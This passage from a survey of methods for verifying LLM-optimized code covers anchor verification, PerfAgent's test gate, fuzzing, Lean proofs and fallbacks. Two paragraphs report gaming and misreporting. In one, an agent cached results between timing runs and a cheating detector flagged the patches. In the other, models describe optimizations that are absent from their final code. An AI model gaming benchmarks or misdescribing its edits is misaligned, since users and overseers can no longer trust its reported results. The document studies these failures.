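All these results look better than they should because the same tests were used to select and grade the answers. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong but pass the tests. Among eight independent answers, the chance of at least one such answer is 34%. If that answer is also the fastest, perhaps because it skips a necessary step, Best@8 selects it and counts it as correct. Only a second set of tests, not used for selection, could reveal the mistake.

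### Anchor verification

Ye and colleagues use the slow but working program as an "anchor" for testing the new one, in three steps:

1. A language model reads the slow program, explains what it does and writes test inputs, including edge cases.
2. The system runs the slow program on each input and records the output as the expected result. It discards inputs in the wrong format.
3. The system runs the optimized program on the same inputs. If the program fails, the model receives the error and repairs it.

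For the program that sums the numbers from 1 to n, the model might propose 0, 10 and 50,000 as inputs. The loop prints 0, 55 and 1,250,025,000. The unsafe 32-bit formula matches the first two outputs but typically prints −897,458,648 for the third, so the model gets feedback that the formula fails when n is 50,000.

Ye and colleagues took one answer per problem from their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, then had DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, write test inputs and repair the answers. For comparison, they also had DeepSeek-V3 write complete tests, with both inputs and expected outputs. They graded the results with PIE's test suite.

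| Source of the expected outputs | Before repair | One round | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 61.55% | 69.53% | 70.76% | 71.57% |
| The slow program | 61.55% | 74.54% | 77.81% | 79.24% |

One round of anchor verification repaired about 127 more programs than it broke. The average speedup also rose, from 5.22× to 6.08×, because a repaired program counts at its real speedup instead of 1×. In ECCO, revising with execution results lowered correctness for every model, but those revisions used only a few public tests and were also meant to make the code faster.

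To measure how much running the slow program helps, a control experiment had DeepSeek-V3 write the inputs as before, then predict each output by reading the slow program instead of running it. About 16% of the predictions were wrong, and correctness after one round was 70.86%, nearly four points lower than with real outputs. A wrong prediction can make a correct program look broken, and the model may then introduce errors while trying to fix it.

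Some of the improvement came from having a second model review the code. Correctness rose to 65.64% when DeepSeek-V3 explained each program line by line and revised it without any tests. The results also depended on which model made the repairs. When the general instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B made them, anchor verification reached 67.28% correctness, but explaining and revising the code line by line lowered correctness slightly, to 61.14%.

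The method also worked on Python. On 756 programs, DeepSeek-V3's repairs raised correctness from 89.27% to 95.35%, reducing the number of broken programs from about 81 to about 35.

Running the slow program adds almost no time. In a timing with GPT-4o, writing the inputs took 7.24 seconds, running each version took 0.22 seconds, and the repair took 15.16 seconds. Writing complete tests took slightly longer overall because the model also had to produce the outputs.

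This works only if the old program finishes in a reasonable time. For very slow programs, Ye and colleagues suggest discarding any input on which the program exceeds a time limit. That would keep testing practical but, like the time limit on PIE's own tests, could remove the largest and most revealing inputs.

### PerfAgent's test gate

Coding agents can run a project's tests, but they often run too few. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, give this as one of three reasons that agents do worse than experts. The other two are that agents miss the real bottleneck and that they stop after the first modest speedup. Their system therefore does not leave the decision about testing to the agent.

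Whenever the agent submits a patch, PerfAgent rebuilds the project and runs only the tests that the patch affects. It selects them using a record of which lines each test executes, which cut the number of tests by 47% to 99%, depending on the task. If the build or a test fails, the agent gets the error output. If everything passes, it gets the measured speedup and a profile showing where the program now spends its time. The agent can submit up to five patches, and PerfAgent keeps the fastest one that passed.

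Deng and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.1 on GSO's 102 tasks and on SWE-fficiency-Lite, a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks. They also tested versions with some of the feedback removed. In the table, "faster" means at least 1.2 times the original speed.

| Setup | GSO: correct | GSO: faster | Lite: correct | Lite: faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, no loop | 88.2% | 46.1% | 82% | 47% |
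| Loop with timing only | 91.2% | 67.6% | 80% | 64% |
| Timing and tests | 96.1% | 47.1% | 93% | 64% |
| Timing and profile | 95.1% | 70.6% | 83% | 73% |
| PerfAgent (all three) | 96.1% | 77.5% | 90% | 83% |

The full system scored about eight points higher on correctness than OpenHands on both benchmarks, but the two also differ in their underlying agent software. Comparing versions that differ only in the tests shows the effect of testing more clearly. Adding tests to the timing loop produced five more correct patches on GSO and 13 more on SWE-fficiency-Lite. When the agent already had the profile, adding tests produced one more on GSO and seven more on SWE-fficiency-Lite. Each setup ran only once, so differences of a few tasks may be chance.

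SWE-fficiency-Lite checks correctness with the projects' existing tests, and PerfAgent's gate probably ran many of the same ones, which may partly explain the larger gains on that benchmark. GSO uses hidden tests that call the optimized function in different ways, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the gate prevents faults its own tests don't cover.

On GSO, adding tests without the profile also reduced the share of patches that made the code faster from 67.6% to 47.1%. The agent may have become more cautious or used up its budget on repairs. With both tests and the profile, the agent was correct as often as with tests alone and achieved the most speedups, so adding tests need not lead to fewer speedups.

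The weaker model, Kimi K2, gained more. With two versions from 2025, correctness rose from 64.7% to 89.2% on GSO and from 74% to 87% on SWE-fficiency-Lite. However, the gate tracks only which Python lines a test executes, so it may skip tests that would catch a fault in a library's C code. About 59% of the experts' patches in GSO change non-Python code.

To find an upper limit on how much selection could help, Deng and colleagues ran OpenHands five times per task and used the benchmarks' hidden tests to pick the best patch. On 99% of tasks, at least one of the five patches was correct. Real users don't have hidden tests, and the five runs cost $11.01 per GSO task, compared with $2.88 for PerfAgent.

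A loop also gives an agent more chances to exploit its feedback. In an earlier version of the timing-only loop, the agent saw the average time over repeated runs of the SWE-fficiency-Lite script. A cheating detector flagged 18 of the agent's fast patches, and 14 of those saved results or other data from one run to use in the next. Deng and colleagues then timed only the first run, and the number of flagged patches fell to three. Output tests may miss patches that reuse saved results, because those results can be correct.

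### Generated inputs as a routine step

Existing tests are easy to run, but they miss some errors. In Dristi and Dwyer's fuzzing study, about one in 14 rewrites that passed the tests was still wrong. Fuzzing every optimized function before accepting it would catch many of these.

The main obstacle to differential fuzzing used to be setting it up. Dristi and Dwyer automated the setup in DIFUZZI because it had taken substantial manual effort in their earlier studies.

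Fuzzing can also be too slow, since it may need thousands of runs and a single run of a scientific program can take hours. FuzzyFlow, a 2023 system by Schaad and colleagues, extracts only the part of the program that an optimization changes, called a cutout. The cutout includes everything the changed part reads and everything it writes that later code might use. If the old and new cutouts always write the same values, the rest of the program can't behave differently.

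If an optimization changes only the second of four matrix multiplications in a program, FuzzyFlow tests that multiplication alone, using generated matrices as input. Schaad and colleagues report that this made testing up to 528 times faster. The benefit shrinks as the change grows, and language models often rewrite the whole algorithm, which leaves little code to exclude from the test. A short function may also be quick enough to fuzz as a whole.

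Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, planted 36 faults in nine programs to measure how many generated tests would catch. Agents had written the tests to compare command-line programs with translated versions of them, using fuzzing and records of which code had already run to find new inputs. The generated tests caught 28 of the faults, while the hidden tests of an existing benchmark caught 17.

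In a larger check, however, the generated tests caught only 101 of 190 faults, or 53%. Some of the other 89 may never change what the program prints, so the detection rate for harmful faults is probably higher. Even so, generated tests can be much better than a project's existing tests and still miss many faults.

### Proof instead of testing

A proof of equivalence covers every permitted input. For the summing program, it starts from a statement that remains true throughout the loop, called an invariant: after i steps, the total is i(i+1)/2. This is true at the start, when i and the total are both 0. If it is true after i steps, the next step adds i + 1, giving

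i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2

which is the same statement for i + 1. The loop and the formula therefore agree for every n from 0 upward, provided that integers can grow as large as needed. With 32-bit integers the proof fails, because the product can overflow, and the failure leads straight to the missing condition.

Automatic tools can check some optimizations without anyone writing a proof. Alive2 compares LLVM code before and after a change, but it checks only a limited number of loop iterations. Checking a few iterations of the summing loop would not reach the overflow at n = 46,341. According to Ye, Ghai and colleagues, Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of the test programs from LLM-Vectorizer, a system that uses a language model to speed up loops. The rest were not necessarily wrong. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) explains that Alive2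 can run out of time on long instruction sequences and complex formulas.

That paper's system, Trivet, has a language model write a proof that a compiler transformation is valid or propose an input that shows it isn't. Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, makes the final decision. A mistake by the model can waste time but can't make Lean accept a false proof. Other systems rely more on the model's judgment. T-LLM, also from 2026, combines an automatic checker with a language model as judge. Ye, Ghai and colleagues note that it has a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

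Ye, Ghai and colleagues asked an agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, to speed up 189 short functions written in Lean and prove that each faster version was equivalent to the original. For 156 of them, the agent produced a faster version with a proof that Lean accepted. Lean checked each proof in a fresh copy of the code, so the agent could not alter the original function or add convenient assumptions.

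Some of the changes were large. One function finds the longest increasing sequence within a list by trying both taking and skipping each item, so the work can double with every item added. The agent replaced this search with a table of intermediate results, which was about 4,468 times as fast on the test inputs. The proof had to relate each table entry to what the original would have calculated at that point, whatever item came before. The three largest speedups, up to 128,292×, came from replacing repeated sums with formulas. The median speedup was 1.12×.

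These results come from code written in a language designed for proofs. Few real applications are written in such a language, so the researchers built a system that translates C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean. They had the agent optimize 17 translated applications, and it produced 92 proved rewrites. The applications ran faster in 47 of 51 test scenarios, with an average speedup of 1.12×.

But even after optimization, the Lean applications took nearly seven times as long as the originals on average, because translation slowed them far more than optimization sped them up. Translation also failed to preserve some of the programs' behavior. Across 40 translated programs, including the 17, the Lean versions passed 87.7% of the tests that the originals passed. The proofs cover only the step from slow Lean code to fast Lean code, so they don't catch translation errors.

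The proofs also leave out code that reads files or uses a network, because Lean doesn't define what those operations do. Programs with several threads would need a different definition of equivalence, and so would floating-point code whose callers accept small rounding differences. When a proof attempt fails, it's hard to tell whether the rewrite is wrong or the agent just didn't find the proof.

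*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested how well five language models could prove that two programs are equivalent. The models were given 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages with unfamiliar symbols and rules. A checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs when the models had no feedback, and 80% when they could revise their proofs using its error messages. With that feedback, the two strongest models exceeded 97%. Every pair was equivalent, so the study didn't test how models would handle an optimization that breaks a program.

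One pair of programs shows why an explanation in ordinary language isn't enough to show that two programs are equivalent. Both calculate a row of pixels in a fractal image, using two numbers, x and y, that start at 0 for each pixel. The original resets them at the end of each pixel, while the optimized version resets them at the start of the next. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly concluded that the programs were equivalent, but it wrongly assumed in its explanation that x and y always matched between pixels. In one run, x was 0 in the original and 5 in the optimized version between pixels. When asked for a checkable proof, the model eventually wrote an invariant with separate cases for the first pixel, the gap between pixels and the end of the row.

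Models also made mistakes when judging their own proofs. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, refuted 411 claims in the proofs, and the models had accepted 27 of them (6.6%) as true. Even this small share matters because one false claim can invalidate a proof.

In *ProofWright* (2025), agents translate a generated GPU kernel and its PyTorch original into the language of the proof checker Rocq and try to prove that the two match. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a review of language models and compilers, still describes rigorous verification of all transformations at scale as resource-intensive and unsolved.

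A program proved correct can still be slow. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) combines formal verification with a fine-tuned model that postpones calculations until a program needs their results. Its programs took nearly twice as long on average as those from Wyvern, an existing tool for the same optimization, though about 10% of them were faster. Codee's fixed catalog of changes also ruled out some large speedups, whereas an agent that writes its own proofs can choose any algorithm it can prove correct.

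### Asking for unchanged behavior

The easiest precaution is to ask the model in the prompt to keep the program's behavior the same. The prompts in ECCO and in Dristi and Dwyer's study did this, unlike PIE's, but GPT-4o still broke a third of the programs in ECCO and nearly a fifth in the other study.

PerfAgent is prompted to keep the codebase functionally equivalent, test frequently and not tailor its changes to the inputs in the script. Even with these instructions and a test gate, its final patches failed on ten of the 100 SWE-fficiency-Lite tasks.

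Including the sentence in the prompt does not prevent all errors, but these results can't show whether it reduces them because the models, programs and tests differ too much between studies. None of the studies gave one model the same programs with and without the sentence. If the sentence lowered the share of broken programs from 20% to 15%, researchers would need about 900 answers with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to count the answers that return the original program unchanged.

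Telling a model to optimize only when it is safe relies on the model's judgment of its own work. *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* (2026) compared the changes models proposed with the changes they made. A strict check of the code's structure found that 24% to 39% of the proposed optimizations, depending on the model, were missing from the final code. When a language model did the checking, it found 7% to 28% missing. Since models can misdescribe their own edits, their claims that an edit is safe also need checking.

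### Falling back to the original

When a check fails, the user can keep the old program and lose only the time spent on optimization, as PIE's scoring rule assumes.

In Dristi and Dwyer's data, the existing tests caught 731 of the 933 non-equivalent rewrites. Restoring the original code in those cases would reduce the share of wrong programs from 26% to about 6%. The other 202 rewrites would go into use because they passed the tests.

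A program can also fall back while it is running. Ye, Ghai and colleagues describe a guarded replacement, which uses the fast version only when the input meets a stated condition:

result = fast(x) if the condition is true for x, otherwise slow(x)

For the C++ summing program, the condition could be that n lies between 0 and 46,340. The formula is safe in that range, and the original loop handles every other value. The agent then only has to prove that the formula is correct within the range. The proposal is meant for programs that mostly receive one kind of input, but the speed gain was not measured.

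A guard that checks an optimization's assumptions at runtime must take less time than the optimization saves. Checking that n is in range takes almost no time, but checking that a list is sorted means reading the whole list, which takes about as long as the linear search that a binary search would replace. If the caller guarantees a sorted list, the program can skip the check, but it then depends on that guarantee holding.

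Switching to the old code after the new code fails is riskier than using a guard to check the input before either version runs. The new code may already have changed data or written part of a file, and running the old code from the start could repeat those changes.

Neither kind of fallback helps when the check or condition misses an error, and recent models still make errors. In *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization*, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the highest share of equivalent programs, 90%. After five rounds of anchor verification, about 203 of PIE's 978 programs still failed at least one test. A fallback could restore the originals of those that also failed the generated tests, but any that passed the generated tests would replace a working program with a broken one.
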